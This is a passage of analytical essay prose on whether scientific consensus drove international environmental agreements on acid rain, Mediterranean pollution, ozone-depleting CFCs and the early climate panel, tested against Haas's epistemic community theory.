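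If every tonne costs the same to remove, this is much cheaper, but the victim cuts its emissions by 80% while the main source of its acid rain cuts by 5%. In reality each further cut costs more than the last, so the cheapest solution would be less lopsided, but we still could not tell from a map of soils who should pay.

The real obligations were also very unequal. Germany promised to cut sulphur by 87% and Greece by 4%. Germany expected to meet its target under laws it had already passed, so even in the protocol most closely tied to science, the largest commitment followed national policy rather than the model.

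Critical loads are also the clearest example in this case of a regime creating scientific consensus. According to Jan Nilsson, the Swedish expert who promoted them, the idea took hold because industry and negotiators asked for a sounder basis for emission control. Many scientists were sceptical at first, but opinion shifted after the Nordic Council of Ministers held workshops for leading scientists and officials. In 1988 the convention's governing body decided to base new negotiations on the concept and asked every party to map its own critical loads. Researchers then had to agree on simple chemical indicators of damage, such as the ratio of aluminium to calcium in soil water. *From consensus to credibility* (2007) examines the strategies the convention's scientists used to build consensus, and borrows the phrase "stage management" from the sociology of science.

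None of this means the thresholds were made up. The negotiators had asked for a standard, and the maps showed one that they could not meet. Wettestad calculated that even if Britain kept its promise to cut sulphur emissions by 80% by 2010, its emissions would still be about 50% above the ideal level.

Lidskog and Sundqvist (2002), in *The Role of Science in Environmental Regimes*, use LRTAP to argue that science and policy were co-produced. They conclude that science "has no strength in itself" and that institutions and actors give it whatever strength it has. This fits the record well as a claim about influence. No government promoted Gorham's findings, and they had no political effect. In West Germany, a shaky claim about forests transformed policy because parties and newspapers took it up. Britain heard much the same conclusion about fish twice, and seems to have responded only when its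 own industry had paid for the research.

The claim is less convincing if it means that institutions also determined what the scientists found. Norway would have benefited from proof of forest damage but did not get it. The British coal and electricity industries funded six years of research, which did not produce the different conclusion about the fish that would have helped them.

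## The Mediterranean: a scientific network equipped by a UN agency

Haas first developed his theory by studying the Mediterranean, where the coastal states adopted a joint action plan against pollution in 1975, signed a convention in 1976 and added a protocol on pollution from land in 1980. Negotiators on acid rain could use measurements that European laboratories had been making for decades. Many Mediterranean states had too few marine scientists and laboratories to collect comparable data, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) helped to train and equip them after governments had adopted the plan. Haas argues that these scientists changed what governments wanted, but the scientists owed much of their position to an agreement that governments had already made.

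### From oil slicks to a convention

*Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Frantzi, 2007) summarises the early history from Haas's *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990). In the late 1960s and early 1970s, officials in some coastal states began to call for action on marine pollution. They knew little about its types or sources and concentrated on oil from ships, because oil was visible. Participants in scientific meetings then identified many other pollutants and concluded that the most important sources were on land. In 1974 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organisation drafted a treaty.

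Later that year the governments turned instead to UNEP, an agency founded after the 1972 Stockholm conference. Forty marine experts from the region helped UNEP write a broader plan, which the governments adopted in 1975 as the Mediterranean Action Plan. The plan included seven research and monitoring projects covering the full range of pollutants and sources. A framework treaty, the Barcelona Convention, followed in 1976. Its parties committed only to "endeavour to establish" a system for monitoring pollution.

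The order of events partly supports both causal claims. Scientists had identified land as a source of the pollution before UNEP became involved, so UNEP's money cannot explain that finding. But officials were already worried and looking for information when the scientists reported it. The forty experts came in only after governments had asked UNEP for help, so they can't be the reason governments wanted a plan, though they may well be the reason it covered so much more than oil.

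### What UNEP supplied

The plan's research arm was the Co-ordinated Pollution Monitoring and Research Programme in the Mediterranean, or MED POL. Its first phase, from 1975 to 1980, consisted of pilot projects, because the region lacked the staff and facilities for a full survey. Each government named the national research centres that would take part. UNEP and eight other international bodies planned the work with these centres, and UNEP gave the most help to the neediest ones. Evangelos Raftopoulos, whose study of the convention Frantzi cites, judged that this phase largely succeeded in transferring technology and expertise, especially to the less developed countries.

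The laboratories also needed to produce comparable results. If one laboratory finds twice as much mercury in its fish as another, the difference may lie in the fish or in how the laboratories measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency's marine laboratory in Monaco ran training courses and blind comparisons, in which several laboratories analysed the same material and compared their results. In the second phase, from 1981, the coastal states paid into a trust fund according to their wealth and lent staff and services. UNEP continued to pay for individual projects.

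The Mediterranean looks better on the sponsorship test than a panel picked by one interested government. No single coastal state controlled UNEP's budget, and the agency distributed its help according to need rather than enthusiasm for a treaty. However, each government chose its own participating institutes, so a reluctant government could have picked institutes whose scientists were unlikely to cause trouble.

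Frantzi also credits MED POL with introducing governments to marine monitoring and putting the environment on the agenda of countries that had no environment ministry. If she is right, the regime helped create both the experts and the officials who would listen to them.

### Haas's comparison between countries

Haas compared his explanation with two others and found evidence against both. The first is that the plan resulted from the power of France, the dominant state in the region. If so, France would have steered the agreement towards pollutants that concerned it, and cooperation would have varied with French power. But the plan survived the decline of French dominance and even gained support from both France and weaker states. The second is that the industrial north used the plan to impose its economic policies on the developing south. Haas found that the negotiators reached a compromise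 that represented both sides' interests equally.

Neither rival theory explains why some governments were more enthusiastic than others, or why what a government wanted changed over time. Haas's explanation was that scientific experts had more influence in some states than in others. He compared countries and found that those where experts had more influence were more deeply involved in the plan and became its strongest proponents.

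The pattern fits his theory, but a government's concern for the sea could have led it both to employ marine scientists and to support the plan. Tourism alone could have caused that concern, since Frantzi reports that it sometimes supplies 29% or 35% of national product in the region.

Because UNEP helped the neediest, the change-of-position test could be quite informative here, if some governments were hostile at first. Where expertise grew because an outside agency had paid for it, the growth is less likely to be explained by the government's own enthusiasm. That explanation is still possible, because governments decided which institutes received the help.

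### Whether the network came first

Haas introduced the case in *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989), where he says the regime came before the experts' influence. He writes that it "served to empower a group of experts", who could then redirect their governments towards new objectives. These experts acted together across borders and helped bring national policies into line with the regime. In a later essay, *The Enduring Relevance of International Regimes*, he cites the 1989 article as evidence that regimes bring in new groups with their own beliefs about cause and effect.

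A critic who objects that the regime built the network is therefore repeating part of Haas's argument. The objection matters only to the stronger claim, which Frantzi attributes to Haas, that the experts also raised public concern, started the negotiations and helped to create the regime. The network that UNEP equipped from 1975 is not evidence for this claim, which is best supported by the scientific meetings before 1974.

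Haas could reply that UNEP was never an outside sponsor. *Learning to Learn*, which he wrote with Ernst Haas, describes how experts may capture an international secretariat and use it "as a springboard to reach national governments" through technical and financial assistance (Haas and Haas 1995). On this view, people at UNEP already shared the scientists' outlook before they used its budget to recruit allies.

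That may be what happened, but the claim needs evidence that UNEP's staff held those beliefs before the governments approached them. Otherwise a theorist could treat any agency that funds scientists as a member of their community, and sponsorship would never count against the theory. Haas and Haas also write that an organisation learns in this way only if a coalition of dominant member states accepts and advocates the experts' programme. This condition restores some of the role of state power that the Mediterranean study had set aside.

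Frantzi and Lovett (2008) test the theory most directly on this case in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, a version of a chapter of Frantzi's thesis. They conclude that an epistemic community explains how the plan came about but not how it operates now. Haas's article has nearly the opposite emphasis, on what the experts did after the regime existed.

Frantzi and Lovett analysed monitoring data, read the plan's documents and interviewed people who worked with it, but almost all of this evidence concerns the years after 1975. For the plan's formation they rely on Haas's history, so their agreement with him about that period is not independent confirmation. Their negative finding about later decades, however, is new.

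This finding does not refute Haas's claim about the early years. Haas and Haas expected an order based on shared learning to stay stable for "perhaps a decade", and in the Mediterranean that decade would have ended long before the interviews of the mid-2000s. The finding fits less well with Adler and Haas's 1992 argument that experts keep their influence through the institutions they help to create. MED POL was such an institution, but the experts lost much of their influence while it continued to operate.

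### The estimate behind the 1980 protocol

The network more plausibly influenced the 1980 Athens protocol on pollution from land, which governments signed after five years of MED POL. This protocol was politically harder than an agreement on oil because its rules fall on a government's own cities, farms and factories, whereas rules for tankers fall largely on shipping companies.

In 1978 UNEP and six other UN bodies reported on the MED X project, the first attempt to estimate the extent of pollution in the whole sea. They estimated that up to 80% of the pollution came from activities on land. According to Frantzi, the conclusions about land-based sources alarmed UNEP and the Mediterranean governments. She notes that the report used a rapid assessment method instead of real data, and that its sponsors later withdrew it because of errors. UNEP published a study under the same title in 1984,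 four years after the protocol.

An estimate of this kind typically multiplies the size of an activity by an emission factor, which is the amount of waste assumed for each unit of that activity. Suppose a coastal town has 200,000 residents and the analyst assumes that each adds 60 grams of organic waste to the sewage every day. The estimated discharge is then 12 tonnes a day. The method is quick, requires no sampling, and can identify the largest sources in a region with few laboratories. But the estimate is only as accurate as the assumed 60 grams, and it does not measure how much waste stays in the sea or what harm it does.

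As with West Germany's forests, governments seem to have acted on a finding with weak evidence. This time the main conclusion, that most of the pollution comes from land, has held up, and it agreed with what scientists had said before 1974. That conclusion was probably right, but the figure governments also acted on was much less certain.

The finding also passes part of the independence test. Coastal governments did not welcome it, because it moved the blame from passing ships to their own territory. UNEP had less reason to object, since its plan covered land-based sources from the start and would matter more if they were the main problem.

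The experts' influence on the protocol had limits. The text set no targets or deadlines for reducing pollution, and governments did not adopt a programme with specific targets until 1997. A 1985 meeting in Genoa produced the first temporary standards for environmental quality. Ljubomir Jeftic, UNEP's senior marine scientist for the Mediterranean, welcomed them but was disappointed by the slow progress, according to *Mediterranean Sea Becoming Cleaner* (1986).

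### What the monitoring can show

If the experts redirected their governments, pollution should eventually have fallen, or at least risen less than it otherwise would have. *Mediterranean Sea Becoming Cleaner* offered some early grounds for optimism. Between 1975 and 1985, 181 communities on Spain's Mediterranean coast received money for water supply, sanitation and sewage networks, and by 1985 most had adequate facilities. Untreated sewage is a large part of land-based pollution, so this very likely helped. But Spain would have wanted sewers anyway to protect its beach tourism, and the spending alone does not show how much of it the plan caused.

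MED POL's own records are too sparse to settle the matter. Frantzi analysed its data on metals and chlorinated chemicals in marine animals from 1975 to 1993. Of the 812 stations monitoring metals and other trace elements, 727 made fewer than 25 observations in the whole period, counting all substances and species together. The fullest record for mercury, from a station of a research centre in Haifa, had 98 observations from six separate years and showed no obvious trend. The fullest record for PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, had 16 observations from three years.

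The records are weak evidence both for and against Haas. With so few observations, pollution could have fallen or risen substantially without anyone noticing. Even a clear fall would have needed a comparison with what the same countries would have done without the plan to show that the plan worked. Kütting makes a related argument in *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements*, that research on regimes treats each agreement as a closed system and neglects the society around it.

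Monitoring remained patchy long after UNEP helped set up the laboratories. Only eleven countries signed agreements to supply data between 1999 and 2004, although most of the others ran national programmes. One of Frantzi's 25 interviewees said reporting did not always depend on a country's capacity "but rather on their willingness". Others mentioned unreliable national funding, and EU members had to report to Brussels in a different format. The plan also had no permanent scientific advisory board, unlike the conventions for the Baltic and the north-east Atlantic.

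The laboratories' difficulties limited what equipment and training could achieve. Between 1998 and 2004, MED POL and its partners held 22 courses for 481 people, but nobody checked whether the trainees still worked in the same laboratories. Haas's mechanism depends on experts staying in or near government long enough to change its routine, and the number of people trained does not show whether they did.

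Governments did complete the paperwork for the land-based protocol. By 2005 every coastal state had assessed its pollution problems, estimated its 2003 discharges as a baseline for later cuts, and written a national action plan. Frantzi infers that institutions were by then driving the regime more than scientific monitoring was. Her evidence supports this, though the process still involved science. Governments mostly lacked measurements of their discharges, so they calculated the baselines with emission factors, much as in the invented town.

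The method is less useful for checking whether governments keep their promises. If the town builds a treatment plant that removes half its waste, the real discharge falls from 12 tonnes a day to 6, but the calculated figure stays at 12 until somebody changes the factor. If the plant breaks down after that change, the calculated figure stays at 6 while the real discharge rises. Frantzi also found no adequate mechanism for carrying out the action plans, so completing them shows that governments met their duty to plan, but not that they reduced pollution.

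People who worked with the plan disagreed about whether this counted as success. Frantzi asked 25 of them to rank statements about it and found four views. Several of the plan's own staff and the organisations allied with it valued cooperation between divided states as an achievement in itself. The independent researchers and most outside consultants wanted to see legal compliance and a cleaner sea. The Mediterranean case supports Haas's high opinion of the plan fairly well if the standard is cooperation, but the measurements needed to test it against compliance and a cleaner sea are missing.

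## The ozone layer: what was agreed before Montreal and after

In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments promised to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam. Scientists suspected that CFCs were destroying the ozone high in the atmosphere, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage DNA and cause cancer. Scientists proved what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica only after the signing. In London in 1990, governments agreed to give up CFCs altogether. Haas counts the protocol as a success for experts, while his critics point out that governments signed it before the proof. Both can be right, because by 1987 researchers agreed on some claims but not others.

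| Date | Researchers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Two chemists propose that CFCs destroy ozone | |
| 1977–78 | Estimates of the loss keep changing | UNEP sets up a coordinating committee; the United States bans most CFC aerosols |
| 1981–83 | Estimates fall | UNEP's members begin to draft a treaty |
| March 1985 | | Vienna Convention |
| May 1985 | A British team reports the ozone hole | |
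| 1986 | NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and others publish a joint assessment | Informal workshops, then formal talks from December |
| September 1987 | Research aircraft fly into the hole | Montreal Protocol |
| October 1987 – March 1988 | Aircraft data tie the hole to chlorine; a panel finds losses over the northern hemisphere | |
| June 1990 | | London amendments |

### From a hypothesis to the Vienna Convention

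Governments first paid for large-scale research on the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone, because of supersonic aircraft. According to an oral history recorded by the American Institute of Physics, the US Department of Transportation funded 500 scientists to find out what aircraft exhaust would do there. The scientists knew so little about the region that they called it the "ignorosphere".

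In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, noticed that CFCs neither break down nor wash out in the lower atmosphere. The gases drift up until radiation splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a little chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, stresses in his US Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, that the scientists had not set out to condemn CFCs. Public money had helped build their field, but no government had asked for this finding.

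The hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone was disputed for years. According to the New Statesman (2012), hardly any university chemistry department invited Rowland to speak for almost a decade. In 1976 defenders of CFCs suggested that nitrogen in the atmosphere might remove the harmful chemicals, and at a crucial point Rowland himself announced results that weakened his case, before he had checked them thoroughly.

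The models that predicted the loss had to represent well over a hundred reactions, and they also depended on an economic forecast, so chemists who agreed on every reaction could still disagree about the danger. In the notes to Haas's own study of the case, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the predicted harm to health is 90% greater if CFC emissions grow by 2.5% a year than if they grow by 1.2%. Over a century, the faster rate multiplies emissions nearly twelvefold and the slower one just over threefold.

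The United States acted despite the dispute. Oregon banned CFC aerosols first, and a federal ban was in force by October 1978, according to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*. In 1977 Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, so the agency did not need proof of harm. Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted aerosols too. These bans cost manufacturers little because they could already sell pump sprays, roll-on deodorants and cans that used butane.

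UNEP brought 33 countries together in Washington in 1977 and set up a Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer to review the research. UNEP's governing council created a negotiating group in 1981, and the group had a draft convention in 1982 and a specific proposal to control CFCs in 1983, as the chronology in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* shows.

The scientific case was weakening in those same years. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired the international assessments, described the period in a mid-1990s conversation with the sociologist Reiner Grundmann, published as *Interview with Dr. Robert Watson* (2015). The models showed less ozone loss than ever before, a recession was keeping emissions flat, the Reagan administration had little interest in the issue, and the EPA was split over whether it mattered. Growing scientific alarm therefore can't explain why governments began to draft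 a treaty, although the 1974 hypothesis explains what the treaty was about.

The Vienna Convention of March 1985, a framework convention, urged states to control their CFC emissions "to the maximum extent practicable" but set no limits. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) recounts that UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, was so encouraged that he hoped to repeat the "miracle" for climate.

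### The hole and the single assessment

Two months after Vienna, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower in early spring than it had been in the 1960s. No model had predicted this. The team had hesitated to publish such an implausible result, and American and Japanese satellites had missed it because their computers rejected readings so far outside the expected range.

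The finding easily passes the independence test. Britain opposed meaningful controls on CFCs, but scientists it funded had produced the most alarming evidence yet. According to Benedick, the British government stopped financing the mission in 1985 for political reasons, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association paid instead. Its members hoped controls would prove unnecessary but wanted the question settled. Benedick negotiated against Britain, so we should treat his account of its motive with some caution.

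Watson's assessment was already under way. Around 1980 he counted six or seven reviews of ozone science within about two years, from bodies including NASA, the European Community and the British government. Industry could quote the differences between the reviews. Watson wanted everyone to produce a single report together, and found that some of the differences almost disappeared once the scientists met.

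He also had to make the work look less American. Adrian Tuck, a British colleague, worked for his government, so he could not join a NASA project, but he could join one run by the WMO. By 1985 the sponsors included UNEP, the West German research ministry and the European Commission. They could suggest names but had no say in who wrote or reviewed the text. Most scientists' own governments paid for their travel. About 150 scientists produced nearly 1,100 pages, published in 1986. Americans led the work, but scientists paid by reluctant European governments also accepted its conclusions, so an American selection of experts is a poor explanation for those conclusions.

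UNEP then sponsored workshops in Rome and in Leesburg, Virginia, where officials, scientists and company representatives discussed possible controls informally. Formal negotiations on a protocol opened that December.

### What researchers agreed on when Montreal was signed

| Claim | Position in September 1987 |
|---|---|
| CFCs last for decades and reach the stratosphere | Agreed |
| They release chlorine there, which destroys ozone | Agreed; instruments had found chlorine monoxide, and every model predicted losses at about 40 km |
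| Continued emissions would cause a loss of a particular size | Not agreed; predictions changed with each revision of the models |
| Ozone had already declined outside Antarctica | Not shown; 30 years of records for the middle latitudes revealed no significant loss |
| More ultraviolet radiation was reaching the ground | Not shown; the few measurements suggested a decrease |
| The Antarctic hole existed | Agreed |
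| CFCs caused it | Not agreed; scientists had three rival explanations |

The models did not predict a global loss of ozone within the next twenty years at existing emission levels. This explains an apparent contradiction in Benedick's testimony, where he says both that the case for controls rested on "unproven scientific theories" and that scientific consensus was essential to the treaty. Scientists agreed on the mechanism but were uncertain about the size of the danger and about any damage already done.

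Watson wanted negotiators to leave the ozone hole out of their argument. He thought the global threat justified a protocol anyway, and he feared a backlash if governments blamed chlorine for the hole and turned out to be wrong. He says the hole was "irrelevant on paper" for the United States, but he believed it mattered a good deal to the Europeans, because he had shown them the satellite images. The State Department set out its principles for a protocol in November 1986, eighteen months after the British report of the hole, so the officials who left it out of their case certainly knew about it.

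Ground measurements from 1986 had already pointed towards chlorine. Data from aircraft flights out of Punta Arenas, Chile, convinced nearly all specialists, but the preliminary results came out about two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, convened by NASA, reported that ozone had declined over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere between 1969 and 1986.

Scholars and participants disagree about how much the panel settled. Benedick says its report implicated CFCs beyond dispute. In *Ozone and climate governance*, Grundmann (2018) says the report established the decline without a consensus on the causes. Benedick and Grundmann may have different regions in mind. Watson credits the aircraft with settling the cause of the Antarctic hole, and the panel with ending a separate, very contentious argument over whether ozone had declined elsewhere.

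### Whether producers wanted substitutes before the findings

If the largest chemical companies had already developed replacements for CFCs, they would have gained from a ban whatever the scientists said. Five firms in four countries dominated world production, so their interests could well have decided whether governments agreed to one.

The record mostly contradicts this suspicion. Companies had looked for substitutes after the 1974 hypothesis but stopped in the early 1980s, when the models predicted little damage and the threat of regulation receded. Watson thought the pause set the work back by possibly a decade, partly because toxicity tests take years.

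In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, accepted international controls. DuPont, the world's largest producer, issued its own position statement that year. Both moves came after the joint assessment and the report of the ozone hole, but a year before researchers used aircraft measurements to identify the hole's cause. Benedick attributes the industry's change of position to the growing scientific consensus.

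Grundmann also gives a commercial reason. The aerosol ban had reduced American producers' sales, and they complained that European rivals, which faced no similar ban, had an unfair advantage. An international rule would remove that advantage. If he is right, the 1974 hypothesis affected industry partly through an earlier law, which then gave American companies a reason to want a treaty. Fear of new domestic rules probably contributed too. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, credits a petition by the lawyer Alan Miller with compelling the EPA to produce an action plan, though Miller also advised on the paper. The dates alone are not enough to separate these motives.

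A few days after the Trends Panel reported, DuPont promised to phase out CFCs but named no date, citing the lack of substitutes as one reason, according to Multinational Monitor (1990). The search for substitutes had already restarted. Several hundred industry representatives had attended a trade fair for them in Washington in January 1988, four months after Montreal and two months before the panel's report. So companies began to accept limits before the treaty and raced to find replacements after it.

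### Experts, brokers, assessments or leading states

Haas based his study on more than 35 interviews and the files of UNEP and the State Department. He argues that an epistemic community of "atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers" gathered information, persuaded individuals and captured decision-making channels. By influencing the United States and DuPont, its members changed the situation facing every other government and company.

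The difficulty is whom Haas counted as members of this community. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the people he identified, includes Rowland, Molina and Watson, but also Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If the officials who set American policy count as members, the claim that the community influenced American policy is partly true by definition. To avoid this circularity, Haas would need to show that the scientists persuaded these officials, or that officials without such views would have acted differently.

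Watson also fits poorly into an epistemic community as Haas defines it, because members must share a policy aim. He deliberately took no public position on regulation until 1985, because he thought nobody would trust the assessment if its chairman campaigned. When a senator asked him that year, he suggested a freeze and a cut of about 20%. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, concludes that strictly speaking no epistemic community existed before the joint assessments, only a few scientists such as Rowland who demanded bans and whom many colleagues considered extreme.

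Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) focuses on the people who carried the science into politics. According to Hughes, Litfin argues that many scientists were reluctant to say what their results meant for policy, and that anyone could use those results once they were published. "Knowledge brokers", intermediaries between researchers and policymakers, selected and framed the results, and these choices limited which policies seemed reasonable.

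The ozone debate gives her good examples. Rowland coined the phrase "ozone hole", which made a slow thinning seem sudden and visible. He also insisted that the Trends Panel examine the data by latitude and season, because a global annual average could hide a serious winter loss in the north. The panel's success also shows the limits of framing, since dividing the records by season reveals a loss only if the records contain one.

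Edward Parson, in his 2003 book on the ozone regime, argues that authoritative assessments changed what governments and companies did, when the same scientific claims alone, however well verified, had not. This closely fits Watson's experience, though he is judging his own project. Opponents had been able to exploit half a dozen reports that broadly agreed, and lost that advantage when there was one report. The effect of the 1986 assessment is hard to isolate, however, because it appeared while news of the ozone hole was still spreading, and American industry changed its position within months of both.

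Grundmann doubts that consensus drove the Montreal Protocol. In *Ozone and climate scientific consensus and leadership* (2006) he observes that governments adopted ambitious rules on ozone although the science was uncertain, and modest ones on climate although scientists agreed much more widely. He credits pressure from leading countries and the public expectations they created. American diplomats, scientists and environmental groups campaigned abroad so effectively that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them.

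He supports this with a count of newspaper articles. In the weeks before Montreal, the *New York Times* alone ran eight on the subject and the German press ran two. But West Germany was already moving towards eliminating CFCs by 2000, according to a May 1987 *Nature* headline that Haas cites. Press coverage may help explain American enthusiasm, but it doesn't explain differences within Europe well.

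American leadership probably explains why the protocol went as far as it did. In February 1987 Winfried Lang, the Austrian who chaired the talks, thought a cut of no more than 10 to 20% was feasible within a decade. The European Community opposed strong controls, and Benedick's team once found an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Britain then left the three-member group that prepared the Community's position, which made a stricter proposal possible. No scientific discovery in the seven months between Lang's estimate and the protocol accounts for the move from 10 or 20% to 50%.

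But leadership does not explain why the United States chose this cause. Some officials in Washington tried to reverse the US position and suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. President Reagan overruled them. If scientists had not agreed that CFCs destroy ozone, a government with its own CFC industry would have had little reason to defend strict limits, even if it also hoped to restrain foreign competitors. Grundmann is right that the size of the danger was uncertain, but understates how much scientists already agreed about the mechanism.

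### The protocol's own panels and the later cuts

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene expert panels beforehand. The panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. Scientists published assessments in 1989, 1991 and 1994, so governments had a new one before each of their meetings in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992.

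Scientific findings after Montreal showed how weak a 50% cut was. Suppose the atmosphere holds 1 million tonnes of a gas and loses 1% of it, or 10,000 tonnes, a year, while factories emit 60,000. If they halve their emissions to 30,000, the stock still grows by 20,000 tonnes in the first year and levels off only at 3 million. Factories would have to cut emissions by five sixths to stop the growth at once, and by more to reduce the stock.

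Scientists knew before Montreal that CFCs were long-lived, so they could already have done this calculation, but they did not know that the amount already in the atmosphere was dangerous. The Antarctic hole had appeared after chlorine passed about two parts per billion, and by the late 1980s chlorine had reached three parts per billion. Holding it at that level would have made the hole permanent. A government that accepted these findings and wanted the ozone layer to recover had to support something close to a ban.

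The British government's expert group on stratospheric ozone reported in 1987 and again in 1988. By March 1989 the twelve members of the European Community, Britain included, had agreed to ban CFCs. Under the change-of-position test, this is stronger evidence than anything before Montreal, because a government that had resisted controls accepted a ban after receiving a clear adverse finding. However, DuPont's promise had also given European producers less reason to resist controls.

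In London, industrial countries agreed to end CFC production and use by 2000. They also created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Early in the talks, an Indian diplomat had told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The fund answered this objection, which was political rather than scientific.

Governments did not always wait for a panel before tightening the controls further. In early 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the northern hemisphere. The Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out, and President Bush moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995. *The Hole Story* (1992), a hostile account in Reason magazine, points out that the danger had passed within weeks. The parties adopted the same deadline for industrial countries in Copenhagen that November. The long-term case for a faster phase-out was strong by then, but the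 immediate trigger was a warning about a hole that did not form.

The direction of influence differs between the first agreement and the amendments, though less simply than the dates suggest. Before Montreal, scientists' agreement on the mechanism made a treaty worth considering, while American pressure and bargaining set its terms. Science had much more influence on the terms of the London amendments, through the findings of 1987 and 1988. The regime did not produce those findings. NASA and its partners had sent the aircraft to Antarctica before the protocol was signed, and neither the flights nor the Trends Panel depended on the protocol's own panels.

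The regime did help to create agreement on whether the world could manage without CFCs. In 1987, governments that opposed controls said that alternatives did not exist or cost too much. Because of the protocol, companies knew that the market for CFCs would shrink, and they began to invest in replacements. Experts on the technology panels, many of them from these companies, reported which uses could end. The parties then tightened the controls, which gave industry a reason to invest again. Use of the chemicals fell by nearly 95% within ten years, and Parson attributes much of the speed of that decline to this cycle.

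Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that the companies did more than obey regulators, because their control of the technology gave them power over what regulators could demand. His point also applies to the panels, since governments relied on the companies' engineers to learn what was feasible. An industry determined to keep CFCs could have given much more discouraging advice, but by 1990 the leading producers were competing to sell the replacements.

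## How the climate panel was created, 1985 to 1992

The IPCC first met in November 1988 and approved its first report in August 1990. Less than two years later, more than 150 states signed a climate convention. The consensus report came before the treaty, but governments had created the panel that wrote it. Whether governments also created the consensus depends on what scientists had agreed on before the panel existed.

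### What was new at Villach

In October 1985, UNEP, the WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, hosted a meeting of 89 scientists from 29 countries in Villach, Austria. The scientists attended in a personal capacity. They discussed an assessment that Bert Bolin had directed in Stockholm since 1982. Bolin had previously led Sweden's acid rain study. The scientists concluded that the first half of the twenty-first century could bring a rise in global temperature "greater than any in man's history", and they advised governments to take this into account in their emissions policies. They also asked the three hosts to set up a small task force that would start work on a global convention if necessary.

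*The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz 1997) found little difference between the findings of the 1985 Villach conference and earlier ones, although many histories treat the conference as the moment when scientists reached a consensus on global warming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C. A 1980 meeting at Villach, the EPA in 1983 and the 1985 conference all gave the same range. The Stockholm assessment was slightly less certain and put the upper limit at 5.5°C.

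The 1985 conference gave much more weight to other greenhouse gases, such as methane and CFCs. The Stockholm assessment projected that carbon dioxide would double between 2050 and 2100. With the other gases included, the air could contain the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide by about 2030. Bolin recalled that this suddenly made the issue much more urgent, according to the American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026). Scientists had published on the effect of the other gases as early as 1975, but until the mid-1980s most people discussed climate change as a problem of carbon dioxide alone.

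The advice changed more than the science. In 1980 the participants thought it was too early to plan for managing carbon dioxide, and in 1985 they wanted governments to begin. Franz attributes this change to the new emphasis on certain facts, the mix of people in the group, and a growing belief that governments could act on global environmental problems. The Vienna Convention on ozone was then seven months old and probably encouraged that belief. If so, one regime influenced what scientists asked for on another issue. But the convention cannot explain their estimate of the warming, which was already six years old.

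UNEP had an interest in the outcome. It had provided most of the money for the Stockholm assessment, and its 1985 planning document called for a climate convention. Yet the conference's estimate matched that of the US Academy, which in 1983 had advised governments to wait and see. The conference was also more cautious than the Stockholm assessment, which attributed the warming observed so far to greenhouse gases. The participants at Villach said only that the two were consistent. UNEP may have influenced who came to Villach and what they recommended, but its money poorly explains what they believed about the climate.

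### Tolba's letter and the advisory group

After Villach, UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, began working toward a climate convention. He consulted the WMO and ICSU, and wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, to urge American action. The United States emitted more greenhouse gases than any other country and paid the largest share of the UN's costs, so he needed its support.

In July 1986 the three organisations created the task force that the Villach scientists had requested, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG). Agrawala lists six members, two from each organisation, among them Bolin. Bolin was ambivalent about the group because "it had no money and no muscle". The group had no specific list of issues to cover and did not have to report to its sponsors' governing bodies or to national governments. One observer compared its members to private consultants to the heads of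 the three organisations.

Another member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in the autumn of 1987, one at Villach and one at Bellagio in Italy. Campaigners and officials took part as well as scientists, and many AGGG members were too busy to have much control over the meetings. The Bellagio participants proposed that governments keep warming below 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala objects that no research could support a single threshold for every ecosystem and economy. He adds that scientists have no special qualification to decide how much warming is tolerable.

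The AGGG resembled Haas's epistemic community more closely than the panel that replaced it did. Hughes says the group behaved as Haas's model predicts, because it brought together some of the most active scientists and promoted policies through workshops and conferences. But Haas's mechanism also requires experts to reach the ministries, and the AGGG had no formal way to do that. Most of the officials who would have to carry out a climate policy had little idea what the group was doing. It held its last meeting in 1990.

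### The compromise in Washington

In 1986 a board of US federal agencies discussed how to answer Tolba. Hecht and Tirpak's *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* describes the debate from the inside. Both were EPA officials when they wrote it, and according to Agrawala, Hecht later helped draft a design for the panel, so they are well informed but not neutral.

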